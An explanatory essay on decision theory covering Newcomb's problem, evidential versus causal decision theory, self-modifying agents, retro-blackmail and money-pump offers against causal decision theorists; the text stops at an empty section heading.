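# Failures that decision theories cannot repair from within, and whether a superintelligent agent would escape them

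## What a decision theory is, and when it cannot repair its own failure

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among actions whose outcomes are uncertain. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed many such rules, and the leading ones nearly always lead to the same choice in ordinary life. They lead to different choices in some unusual problems, many of which involve a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice, often by studying its source code, and acts on the forecast. In some of these problems, an agent that follows one rule can foresee that it will end up with less of what it wants than an agent that follows another.

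An agent in that position might try to change its rule, but it must judge the change by the rule it already follows. It may approve the change only if the offer comes before the problem begins, or it may reject the change altogether. According to one conjecture, the Achilles Heel hypothesis, even a superintelligent system could have a lasting weakness of this sort.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is an average over its possible outcomes in which likelier outcomes count for more. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, gives a medical example. A patient has one of two illnesses and must pick one of two medicines. Medicine 1 yields utility 9 against Illness 1 and 3 against Illness 2. Medicine 2 yields 0 and 10. The patient is 40% confident of Illness 1 and 60% confident of Illness 2, so the sums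 are:

- Medicine 1: 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4
- Medicine 2: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6

The patient should take Medicine 2, even though it is the only one that could leave them worse off than their current level of 3.

This example is easy because swallowing a pill neither causes one of the illnesses nor reveals which one the patient has. The probabilities stay at 40 and 60 whatever the patient does. Where a choice does bear on the probabilities, the instruction to maximise expected utility is incomplete, and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, writes the formula so that the gap is visible:

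EU(a) = Σ cr(w : a) × u(w)

The sum runs over the ways w that the world might be, u(w) is the utility of each, and cr(w : a) is the agent's confidence in w on the supposition that it does a, which theories define differently. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of w given that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that w would come about if the agent did a, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause.

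Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use a deterministic program in a deterministic world to show why comparing actions is difficult. The program will take exactly one action, so comparing it with the alternatives requires describing worlds in which the program takes an action it will not actually take. A claim about such a world is a counterfactual, and decision theories differ in how they evaluate these claims. The evidential method conditions on the sentence "the agent takes action a" and works out what else is then likely. The causal method uses a diagram of causes and effects. It cuts the arrows that lead into the action, sets the action by hand, and traces the consequences forward, leaving the past unchanged.

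### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which the two methods disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right.

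| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is proportional to money. An evidential agent calculates:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

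It takes one box. A causal agent looks at the columns of the table instead. Nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whether or not the million is there. The predictor's accuracy is irrelevant to this argument because the comparison is the same for any probability that the box is full. Decision theorists call this a dominance argument.

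The evidential verdict does depend on the predictor's accuracy, but a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to favor one-boxing. Let R be the probability that the predictor is right. One-boxing has the higher evidential value when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. Problems in which the agent's choice is correlated with something it does not cause are called Newcomblike.

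Critics have long complained that no real person will ever face a Newcomb problem. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that realistic cases are possible because the predictor's accuracy only has to pass a low threshold. Groups of people differ in almost everything, so a predictor with enough records could sort participants by background and predict the more common choice in each group. It is harder to ensure that nothing a participant knows about herself changes how likely the prediction is to be right, given her choice. Most presentations leave this condition unstated.

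A vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger shows how easily this fails. A seer with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box. As Neal points out, this contestant can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty, so EDT also recommends taking both. If she doesn't know her classmates' opinions, the problem returns, unless she also has an unusual history (in military intelligence, say) that makes her doubt that the seer's record applies to people like her.

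Neal holds that in realistic cases of this kind the right choice is plainly to take both boxes. He relies on intuitions about concrete cases, which a committed evidentialist need not share. He also thinks that only a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts could achieve near-perfect prediction. In that case a participant cannot tell whether she is the real one or the simulated one, and CDT itself favours one box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, calculate the benefit of one-boxing for an agent that thinks it equally likely to be the simulation or the original. The agent gains an expected 0.5 × $1,000,000, since in the simulation its choice causes the predictor to fill the box, and loses an expected 0.5 × $1,000, for a net gain of $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach works for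 a broad class of problems, but they also describe problems in which the prediction depends discontinuously on the agent's policy, and there no reasonable view of where one might be located always gives the desired answer.

### Asking a theory which theory to install

Choosing a decision theory is itself a decision. Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that one can apply a sufficiently general rule to the question of which rule to use for a whole series of later problems, and that it may recommend a rival. Meacham turns this idea into a test. A complete strategy is a plan that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The test identifies which strategies describe the behaviour of someone who follows the theory, then uses the theory to rank all strategies. The theory is self-recommending if the follower's own strategies rank among the best.

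Failing the test does not always count against a decision theory. A person who expects to forget what she knows, acquire different tastes or give in to temptation has good reason to prefer another strategy to relying on her future judgement. Meacham therefore restricts the test to agents who expect to learn properly from evidence, keep their values and follow the theory, but both EDT and CDT still fail it.

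EDT fails in the version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent can already see what the boxes contain, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them, and it takes both whatever it sees. The predictor foresees this and leaves the million out. An agent that would take only one box whatever it saw would usually find the million in it, so its strategy is better by EDT's own standard.

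The counterexample to CDT involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and offers them to Eve at ever shorter intervals, so that the offers are over within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses Eden, which is worth 10. Each piece, considered alone, is worth taking, because one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So Eve takes them all and finishes at 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing everything would have left her at 0 and stopping after a hundred pieces would have left her very close to 1. CDT ranks stopping far above the strategy that a causal agent carries out.

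Pettigrew thinks failing the test is fatal. If a theory were correct about which options are rationally permissible but classed its own use as impermissible, it would be irrational to use a theory that is always right about rationality, which he regards as absurd. Passing proves little, because the theory that every option is permissible passes, and so does the rule that considers only each option's worst outcome. Pettigrew also shows that a version of ordinary expected utility theory passes, but this version assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world. That assumption excludes Newcomb's problem, so his result doesn't support either side of the dispute over it.

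A decision theory's verdict can also depend on when the choice is made. Soares and Fallenstein consider a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and its exact copy. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and the other program scores 0. By causal reasoning, someone who edits one program after the copying should make it defect, because the edit doesn't change the other program, but someone who writes the code before the copying should make it cooperate, because both programs will run the same code.

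### Foreseen failures and blind spots

One way to sort the failures is by timing. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor will scan a causal agent tomorrow, with 99% accuracy, and that the agent can rewrite its own decision procedure today. Because the rewrite would come before the scan, it would causally affect the prediction. If the agent binds itself to take one box, it expects $990,000; if it does nothing, it knows that it will take both boxes and expects $11,000. By its own causal reasoning, it should pay up to $979,000 for the change. But if it gets no chance to make the change, it will still take both boxes after the scan and most likely leave with $1,000. This is a foreseen failure, meaning a loss that the agent would pay beforehand to prevent but still incurs if nothing has bound it.

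The prediction can also be made earlier. Meacham imagines a predictor who made her forecast before the agent was born, and Cooper and colleagues imagine one who worked from the agent's DNA at birth. In both cases, the contents of the box are already settled at every moment of the agent's life, so binding itself to take one box would cost it $1,000 whether the box is full or empty. It will refuse the change even if it is free, and would pay a little under $1,000 to avoid it, while the one-boxers around it collect their millions. If this counts as doing badly, it is a blind spot: a class of problems on which an agent does badly by its own goals and for which its own theory rejects the remedy or gives it no way to verify one. The agent can understand all of this and still find no point at which its rule favours a change.

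Some philosophers would excuse foreseen failures entirely. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the apple case, argued in 2004 that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in her decision theory. The general claim, which Meacham calls the Binding Principle, is that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects this because an agent who can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and good behaviour there does not excuse bad behaviour in the original. His reason seems right. The loss is also avoidable under other rules, such as doing whatever one would have wanted to bind oneself to at the outset. Updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation, is close to this rule. Functional decision theory reaches similar results by having the agent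 choose as if it fixed the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

Even if we accept the Binding Principle, it does not help when the prediction was made before the agent's birth, because the causal agent can bind itself in that case but does not want to.

### Whether losing shows that the choice was wrong

Causal decision theorists deny that the two-boxer has failed. One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking why they are poor if they are so smart, and Lewis took the title of his 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, from that taunt. He answers that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million", because the opaque box was already empty when they arrived. Allan Gibbard and William Harper had already made the more general point that a skilled predictor who chooses to reward irrational people will make them rich without making them rational.

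Lewis asked whether an evidentialist must accept the moral too, and tried to construct a predictor who rewards whatever choice EDT condemns. The attempt fails because once the predictor convincingly announces that a certain choice goes with a million, that choice has the higher evidential value and EDT no longer condemns it. An evidentialist can therefore never expect, at the moment of choosing, that the irrational option will be the lucrative one, and can consistently go on treating wealth as a sign of rationality. Lewis called the result a standoff. A later paper, *Richness and rationality*, also argues that the taunt does not settle the matter.

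Philosophers have tried to break it. Gibbard and Harper pointed to the transparent boxes, where evidential agents also end up poor. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, each character finds a measure of success on which her own choice wins. The one-boxer replies to the transparent-box case that only people who had the same evidence can be fairly compared, and someone looking at a full box has different evidence from someone looking at an empty one. The two-boxer thinks the fair comparison is between people who had the same money in front of them. With a 90% accurate predictor, two-boxers average $101,000 a round over a long series, and one-boxers facing the same boxes would have averaged $100,000. One-boxers average $900,000 a round in their own series, where two-boxers would have averaged $901,000.

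Frank Arntzenius describes a case in which an evidential agent does worse than a causal agent. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win or lose it. An evidential agent bets on the Red Sox whichever announcement it hears, because a winning bet on them pays $2 rather than $1 and a losing bet costs $1 rather than $2. Over the ten games it should expect to lose $7, while a causal agent bets on the Yankees every time and expects to win $7. Meacham observes that an evidential agent able to bind itself before the announcements would also bet on the Yankees, so this is another foreseen failure.

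Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the latest, 39.03% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% favoured one box, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Decision theorists favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73% to 21%, according to a breakdown by field in *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, but there were only 48 of them.

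Soares and Fallenstein belong to the minority for engineering reasons. They want to specify a procedure that picks good actions for an artificial agent, and they count it as a defect in CDT that its followers score low on problems where high scores are available. A causal decision theorist can accept a good deal of this. If she designs an agent before the predictor examines it, by her own theory she should build a one-boxer, just as the programmer who writes code before the copying should make it cooperate. She disagrees with them about an agent whose choice has already been predicted. They think it should still take one box, which she thinks would be throwing away $1,000.

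## Why a causal agent refuses to protect itself from retro-blackmail

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and its copy, CDT's advice to a programmer depends on whether she acts before or after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein also consider what happens when the program does its own editing. Their agent follows CDT, can rewrite its own code, and cares only about its own score. The payoffs are the same as before, and there are four steps:

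1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. The agent and the copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. The two play.

At step 1 the agent can see that two causal agents will defect against each other and score 1 each. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and both will score 2. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, and the agent should give up anything less than 1 unit of utility to get it.

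Suppose the agent misses that chance. The same rewrite is available at step 3, but now the agent's choice has no effect on the copy's code. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates. Since a lone defector scores 3 and leaves the other program with 0, the agent expects:

- Rewrite and cooperate: 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p
- Stay the same and defect: 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is better by exactly 1, whatever p is. The agent therefore rejects the rewrite, and would give up almost 1 unit to avoid it. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect.

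The agent has the same preferences at step 3 as at step 1, has forgotten nothing, and may know that its copy will do whatever it does. But at step 1 the copy's code is an effect of the agent's choice, and by step 3 CDT holds that code fixed. The agent therefore compares its options by imagining one program cooperating while its duplicate defects, which cannot happen. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its way of evaluating counterfactuals. Here the target changes over time even though the preferences stay the same.

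The copy does not have to be exact. If the opponent matches the agent's action 90% of the time, agents who cooperate average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and agents who defect average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. A causal agent still defects, because it ignores the match and uses the same probability p that the opponent cooperates for both actions, which gives 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting.

### Son of CDT

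A causal agent that could install any decision rule would not keep CDT. Suppose it rewrites its code at noon on Monday and expects to face several Newcomb predictors later that week. One will scan it on Tuesday, so the new code should take one box from her. Another scanned it on Sunday and worked out from the old code what the new code would do. The rewrite can't change her forecast, so the new code should take both boxes from her.

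So the code that looks best to the agent on Monday takes one box if the predictor got her information after noon that day, and both boxes if she got it before. This successor is usually called Son of CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the moment when the causal agent wrote the code as having "magical significance" for the successor. Son of CDT takes account of correlations between its choices and other people's predictions only if the predictions are causally downstream of that moment.

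Further rewriting does not remove the exception. When Son of CDT builds agents of its own, they keep the same cut-off, as Arbital points out. Son of CDT has no reason to move it. With a Wednesday cut-off, its successors would mishandle Tuesday's predictor, and with a Saturday one they would, by its own standard, throw away $1,000 whenever they met Sunday's predictor.

This derivation assumes that other people respond only to what the agent does or will do. If someone paid agents for running a particular kind of code, such as code that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, a causal agent might install that code. A payment could even lead it to drop the exception for old predictions, but it would do so to get the payment, not because it had come to see the exception as a mistake.

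Son of CDT carries out advice familiar from the philosophical literature. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides Newcomb's problem into the time before the predictor has gathered her information and the time after. In the first stage, people can still influence whether the million goes into the box, so they should commit to taking one box. In the second, the rational choice is to take both. This advice is sensible for anyone who gets a first stage. But if the predictor works from an agent's original source code, the first stage ended when someone finished writing that code, so the agent never had a chance to commit.

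### Two kinds of blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein describe how a blackmailer could exploit this. They begin with counterfactual blackmail, a version that a causal agent can guard against. An artificial agent has become rich by trading on the stock market. A researcher known for honesty obtains its source code and can predict its behavior perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

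Once the virus is released, the agent loses $100 million if it pays and at least $150 million if it refuses, so CDT recommends paying. The researcher can see this in the agent's code and releases the virus, and the agent loses $100 million. If the code had shown that the agent would refuse, the researcher would not have released the virus, because an unpaid threat costs the researcher $150 million too. Even a researcher with no aversion to risk would need to be more than 60% confident of payment, since at 60% the expected gain (0.6 × $100 million) equals the expected loss (0.4 × $150 million).

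Refusal can be the better policy even when the prediction is imperfect. Suppose the researcher correctly predicts 90% of payers and 90% of refusers, and releases the virus whenever the prediction is that the agent will pay. Agents who pay lose an average of 0.9 × $100 million = $90 million. Agents who refuse lose an average of 0.1 × $150 million = $15 million, because the market crashes in the 10% of cases where the researcher wrongly predicts that they will pay.

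If a causal agent learns that the researcher is about to steal its code while it can still bind itself to refuse, CDT recommends doing so at almost any price below $100 million. So counterfactual blackmail is a failure the agent can foresee, as it can in a version of Newcomb's problem where the scan happens tomorrow.

Retro-blackmail differs only in that the researcher has the agent's *original* source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. Both know this. The researcher must therefore use the old code to predict whether the agent would accept a patch that makes it refuse all such demands and, if it would not accept the patch, whether it would pay.

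The patch looks like an obvious precaution. A program that accepts it will refuse to pay, the researcher can foresee this, and the virus stays unused. But a causal agent treats the program that the researcher is studying as a separate thing, whose choice it cannot affect. It therefore compares four cases (losses in millions of dollars):

| | The studied program accepts the patch | The studied program declines it |
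|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts the patch | 0 | 150 |
| The agent declines it | 0 | 100 |

In the left-hand column there is no blackmail, so the patch makes no difference. In the right-hand column the virus is coming anyway, and an agent with the patch refuses to pay and loses $50 million more than an agent without it. Declining the patch is never worse and may be better, so the causal agent declines it. The studied program is the same program in the same situation, so it declines too. The researcher sees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million.

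The agent and the studied program run the same code, so only two of the four cases can occur. Either both accept and the agent loses nothing, or both decline and the agent loses $100 million. The argument for declining depends on the top-right case, where the agent accepts and the studied program declines.

The agent might even pay to avoid the patch. If it believes with probability q that the studied program will have declined the patch, it expects installing the patch to cost it q × $50 million. The value of q depends on how one draws CDT's diagram of causes and effects. One consistent way of drawing it makes q equal to 1, and Soares and Fallenstein observe that the agent would then pay $49 million to stop anyone from installing the patch. It would later pay the blackmailer $100 million, for a total of $149 million. The agent would count this as saving $1 million, because it believes it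 would have lost $150 million with the patch.

The case against CDT has a small gap here. If the agent is certain that the studied program accepts the patch, then q is 0, the patch costs nothing, and CDT is indifferent. An agent that began with this belief could accept the patch without violating CDT. But the slightest doubt would make it decline, and CDT gives no reason to start with one belief rather than the other.

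The agent would decline the patch even before the researcher stole anything, because no rewrite can change the original code or what someone might later infer from it. Son of CDT would pay as well. Anyone who kept a copy of the original code, such as a former employee with an old backup, can put the agent in this position at any time.

In the copied agent's Prisoner's Dilemma, CDT recommended the rewrite at step 1 but advised against it at step 3, so the agent could regret having missed its chance. Retro-blackmail is a blind spot because it gives the agent no such chance to miss. From the moment the agent starts running, CDT recommends declining the patch and paying if the demand comes.

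The people who write the original code can still influence the researcher's forecast, so by causal reasoning they should build an agent that refuses. But if they build one that pays and later patch it to refuse, in a way nobody could have predicted from the original code, they may do harm. The researcher will still expect payment and release the virus, and the patched agent will refuse and lose $150 million. The case in the top right of the table can therefore occur when the change comes from outside the agent. A causal agent treats its own decision as an outside change of this kind, which may be a mistake.

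Choosing whole policies in advance is not enough to fix this. Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that picks the best policy and then sticks to it whatever it observes. This variant refuses to pay in ordinary counterfactual blackmail, but it pays the retro-blackmailer because it still treats the studied program's behaviour as independent of its own. To accept the patch, an agent has to reason as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein favour this approach but acknowledge that they have no fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

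### Whether paying is a mistake

A causal decision theorist can accept all these sums and still think that the agent did nothing wrong. By the time the demand arrives, the virus is already in the market, and refusing to pay will not remove it. The agent can lose $100 million by paying or $150 million by refusing. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, discusses the principle that people should not choose an act if they know that some identifiable alternative would leave them better off. This principle would support the causal theorist's reply, because refusing to pay violates it.

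Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single acts should also accept it for sequences of choices, and he describes a case in which CDT violates the sequential version. CDT does not violate it in retro-blackmail. The agent declines the patch and then pays. The alternative, accepting the patch and refusing to pay, is $50 million worse if we hold the release of the virus fixed, as CDT does. So the agent's behaviour is consistent over time by its own standard, and a critic who wants to show that it went wrong has to reject that standard.

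Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, gives the causalist another way to describe the situation by comparing it with the toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a billionaire will pay someone a fortune tonight if she sincerely intends to drink a mildly unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She keeps the money whether or not she drinks, so she has an excellent reason to form the intention but, when tomorrow comes, no reason to drink. Burgess concludes that a reason to intend an act need not be a reason to do it. In ordinary counterfactual blackmail, the agent likewise has good reason to become the kind of agent that refuses, but once the virus is out it has no causal reason to refuse.

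That account does not extend to retro-blackmail, where a causal agent has no reason even to form the intention. The causalist has to say instead that the agent was unlucky to come into existence with code that marks it as someone who pays, and that it does the best it can given that code. Lewis similarly held that the two-boxer never had the million dollars available to choose.

However, unlike a predictor who sets out to reward irrational people, the blackmailer does not care which theory the agent follows or whether its reasons are good. An agent that refuses out of pride is as safe as one that refuses on principle. Agents lose money here because they would hand it over, which makes it harder to dismiss the loss as an arbitrary penalty for being rational. Even so, the causalist must advise an agent already running to decline the patch, which leaves it a target for anyone who has its original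 code.

Not all causalists accept this conclusion about CDT. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem and drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle. An ordinary causal model begins with the act, but Spohn uses what he calls a reflexive model, which also represents how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it. Soares and Fallenstein credit him with independently arriving at the idea that the agent should think of itself as choosing the output of its decision procedure and not just a physical movement. Whether the result still counts as CDT is partly a matter of labels, but an agent that already follows the ordinary version has no causal reason to switch to Spohn's to deal with predictions made in its past.

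### Whether the agent could be the simulation

Another defence of CDT leaves the theory alone and changes the agent's beliefs about whether it is the original or a simulation. If the researcher predicts the agent by running its code, an agent considering the patch may itself be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues examine this idea in general. In their simplest example, Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives equal odds to being the simulation and the original finds one-boxing better by $499,500.

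They do not discuss blackmail, but the same method applies. Suppose the agent considering the patch thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the researcher's simulation, and expects agents like itself to decline. If it is the simulation, accepting the patch will cause the researcher to hold back and save the original agent $100 million. If it is the original, accepting will cost $50 million. The expected gain from accepting is 0.5 × $100 million − 0.5 × $50 million = $25 million, so CDT now recommends the patch. The researcher stole the code long ago, but this does not matter because the simulation is happening now and the agent might be in it.

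The defence works only if the simulated agent cares about the original's money. An agent that cared only about its own balance inside the simulation would have no reason to make the sacrifice.

The agent's choice also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be the simulation. Suppose it puts the probability at one in four. If it expects to decline the patch, accepting looks worse by $12.5 million (0.25 × $100 million − 0.75 × $50 million), so it declines. If it expects to accept, accepting looks better by $37.5 million (0.25 × $150 million), so it accepts. In the simulation, declining would trigger the virus against an original that refuses to pay, at a cost of $150 million, and in the real world there is no virus and the patch is harmless. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, and CDT does not determine which one the agent should start with.

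The probability that an agent should assign to being a simulation is disputed. Cooper and colleagues consider a Newcomb predictor who is right 75% of the time, so one-boxing yields an average of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. We can imagine that this predictor tosses a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates the agent and follows its choice. One method keeps heads and tails equally likely and divides the tails half between the simulation and the original, which gives the agent a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. Another, called thirding, weights each possibility by the number of copies of the agent in it, which gives 1/3. CDT recommends one-boxing under both methods, by $249,250 under the first and about $332,667 under thirding, but in a problem with closer stakes the two methods could lead it to different choices.

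To see how far the approach extends, Cooper and colleagues let other people's behaviour depend on the agent's policy in almost any way, where a policy may include randomising between actions. Their main result covers every case in which this dependence is differentiable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the agent's actions have small and smoothly varying effects. For these cases, they construct beliefs about where the agent might be under which CDT always permits the policy that is best as judged beforehand. This means that an agent who expects to follow that policy sees no gain in doing anything else. The agent can treat itself as possibly being any part of the world whose behaviour depends on its own, such as a thought in the predictor's mind, so it doesn't have to believe that anyone is literally simulating it.

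Permission is weaker than a recommendation, as their example of two bank robbers shows. Dorothea and her twin Theodora each have to decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both stay silent, 5 if only she testifies, 2 if both testify and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora decides twice, with a drug wiping her memory in between, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three independent simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. By thirding, Dorothea has a 6/7 chance of being one of the six simulations and a 1/7 chance of being the real Dorothea.

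CDT then permits three policies. The best policy available is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88, which gives Dorothea an expected 2.19. She may also always testify, which gives her 2.08. CDT permits this because, if she expects to testify, a single simulation that stayed silent would be outvoted by the other two and change nothing, while staying silent as herself would lower her payoff by 2. The third permitted policy, staying silent with a probability of about 0.36, gives her 1.68 and is the worst she could follow. CDT still permits it because the theory tests a policy only against small departures, and none of these looks better at 0.36, even though larger departures in either direction would be better.

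CDT may not even permit the best policy when the predictor's action depends discontinuously on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues prove this with an example in which a predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if she foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, leaving the bottle alone is worth 0 and drinking poison is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is in the predictor's simulation, its choice makes no difference, because the original will leave the bottle alone whether or not the wine is poisoned. If it is the original, the wine is safe and drinking is worth 1. Under CDT, it should therefore drink, so CDT does not permit the best policy.

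This result holds under any reasonable view about where the agent might be. The proof assumes only that an agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of itself that exists, and none to being in a situation that its own policy rules out. The positive results also depend on the agent and its copies being able to randomise independently, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary too.

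A blackmailer could easily fall outside the guarantee. Suppose the researcher can read the probability of payment from the code and releases the virus only if that probability is at least 95%. The researcher's response then jumps at 95%. If an agent is certain to pay, slightly raising its chance of refusing would not change the researcher's decision and would only add to the agent's expected loss, so paying can remain stable.

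The researcher might also make the simulation easy to tell apart from the original. Cooper and colleagues mention a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins whose shoes are different colours. If an agent assumes it can only be someone with exactly its own observations, it can rule out being the other twin, so CDT again recommends defection. A retro-blackmailed agent that reasoned this way would lose the defence as soon as it noticed something the researcher had left out of the simulation.

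## How a causal agent pays to avoid its own later choice

A retro-blackmailed agent loses money because someone threatens it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller whom the agent could ignore. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1 or walk away. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take, so both boxes contain money if she expected no purchase. She is right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no source of randomness that she cannot predict.

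A buyer who takes a box finds money in it only if the seller was wrong. The buyer pays $1 and gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, for an average loss of $0.25, so EDT recommends not buying.

A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed and estimates how likely each box is to contain money. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller expected it to buy nothing, Box 1 and Box 2, respectively. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and Box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The agent therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting a profit of at least $0.50. Once it has paid, it takes its own choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, as it knew beforehand it would.

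The seller doesn't need to predict very accurately. CDT recommends buying whenever the prize is more than $2, so a seller who is right only 55% of the time could offer $2.10. The buyer would value at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, while the seller would pay out an average of 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95. People are often this predictable even when it costs them money. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

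Lewis defended two-boxers by arguing that nobody ever gave them a choice about having the million. That defence doesn't apply to this buyer, who could have kept the dollar. The Adversarial Offer also matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem, because few people would put up a million dollars just to make a philosophical point, but anyone who can predict a causal agent can use the offer to make money.

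### The opt-out

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that, for $0.20, she will not make the offer at all. She has not tried to predict the answer to this, and the buyer cannot bind itself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. The buyer knows that it will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box, so it compares:

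- Pay on Monday: −$0.20
- Wait, then buy a box on Tuesday: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The agent pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A Dutch book is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. The scheme works just as well if a third party makes the prediction, fills the boxes and tells the seller nothing, so it doesn't depend on her having an unfair advantage.

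The agent's reasoning on Monday is sound, and the problem comes from its choice on Tuesday. An agent that followed EDT on Monday and expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, as would someone who shared a bank account with a CDT agent. On Monday, the agent treats its future purchase like any other event it can forecast, so it takes into account that the box it buys will probably be empty. On Tuesday, the purchase is a present option, and the agent, following CDT, ignores what its choice reveals about the box.

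In Newcomb's problem and the copied program's Prisoner's Dilemma, a causalist can explain the agent's change of mind by the scan or the copying, after which the agent can no longer influence the prediction or the copy. But here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, before both of the buyer's decisions, and nothing that happens between Monday and Tuesday could explain why the buyer should see Tuesday's purchase differently.

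The agent foresees the loss, which is why it pays to prevent it. If it could bind itself to buying nothing for free, it would, because $0 is better than −$0.20. Understanding the problem is not enough to avoid the loss, because the agent already understands it and will still value one of the boxes at $1.50 or more on Tuesday.

If the agent could bind itself on Monday to any purchase it liked, however, it would commit to buying a box. Sunday's prediction is already in the past, so by causal reasoning one of the boxes looks worth $1.50 on Monday too. The agent would then save the $0.20 but take on an expected loss of $0.25. CDT prefers committing to buy nothing over committing to buy a box only if the commitment comes before the prediction. Son of CDT also treats predictions differently depending on whether they come before or after the commitment.

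Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same limit in a variant they call policy-CDT, which follows whatever plan it would have committed to before its first decision. It refuses to pay on Monday but still buys a box on Tuesday. Its recommendations can also depend on whether the agent faced a trivial decision earlier. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Policy-CDT takes one box only because the peppermint decision came before the scan.

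### Turning down a free $1,000

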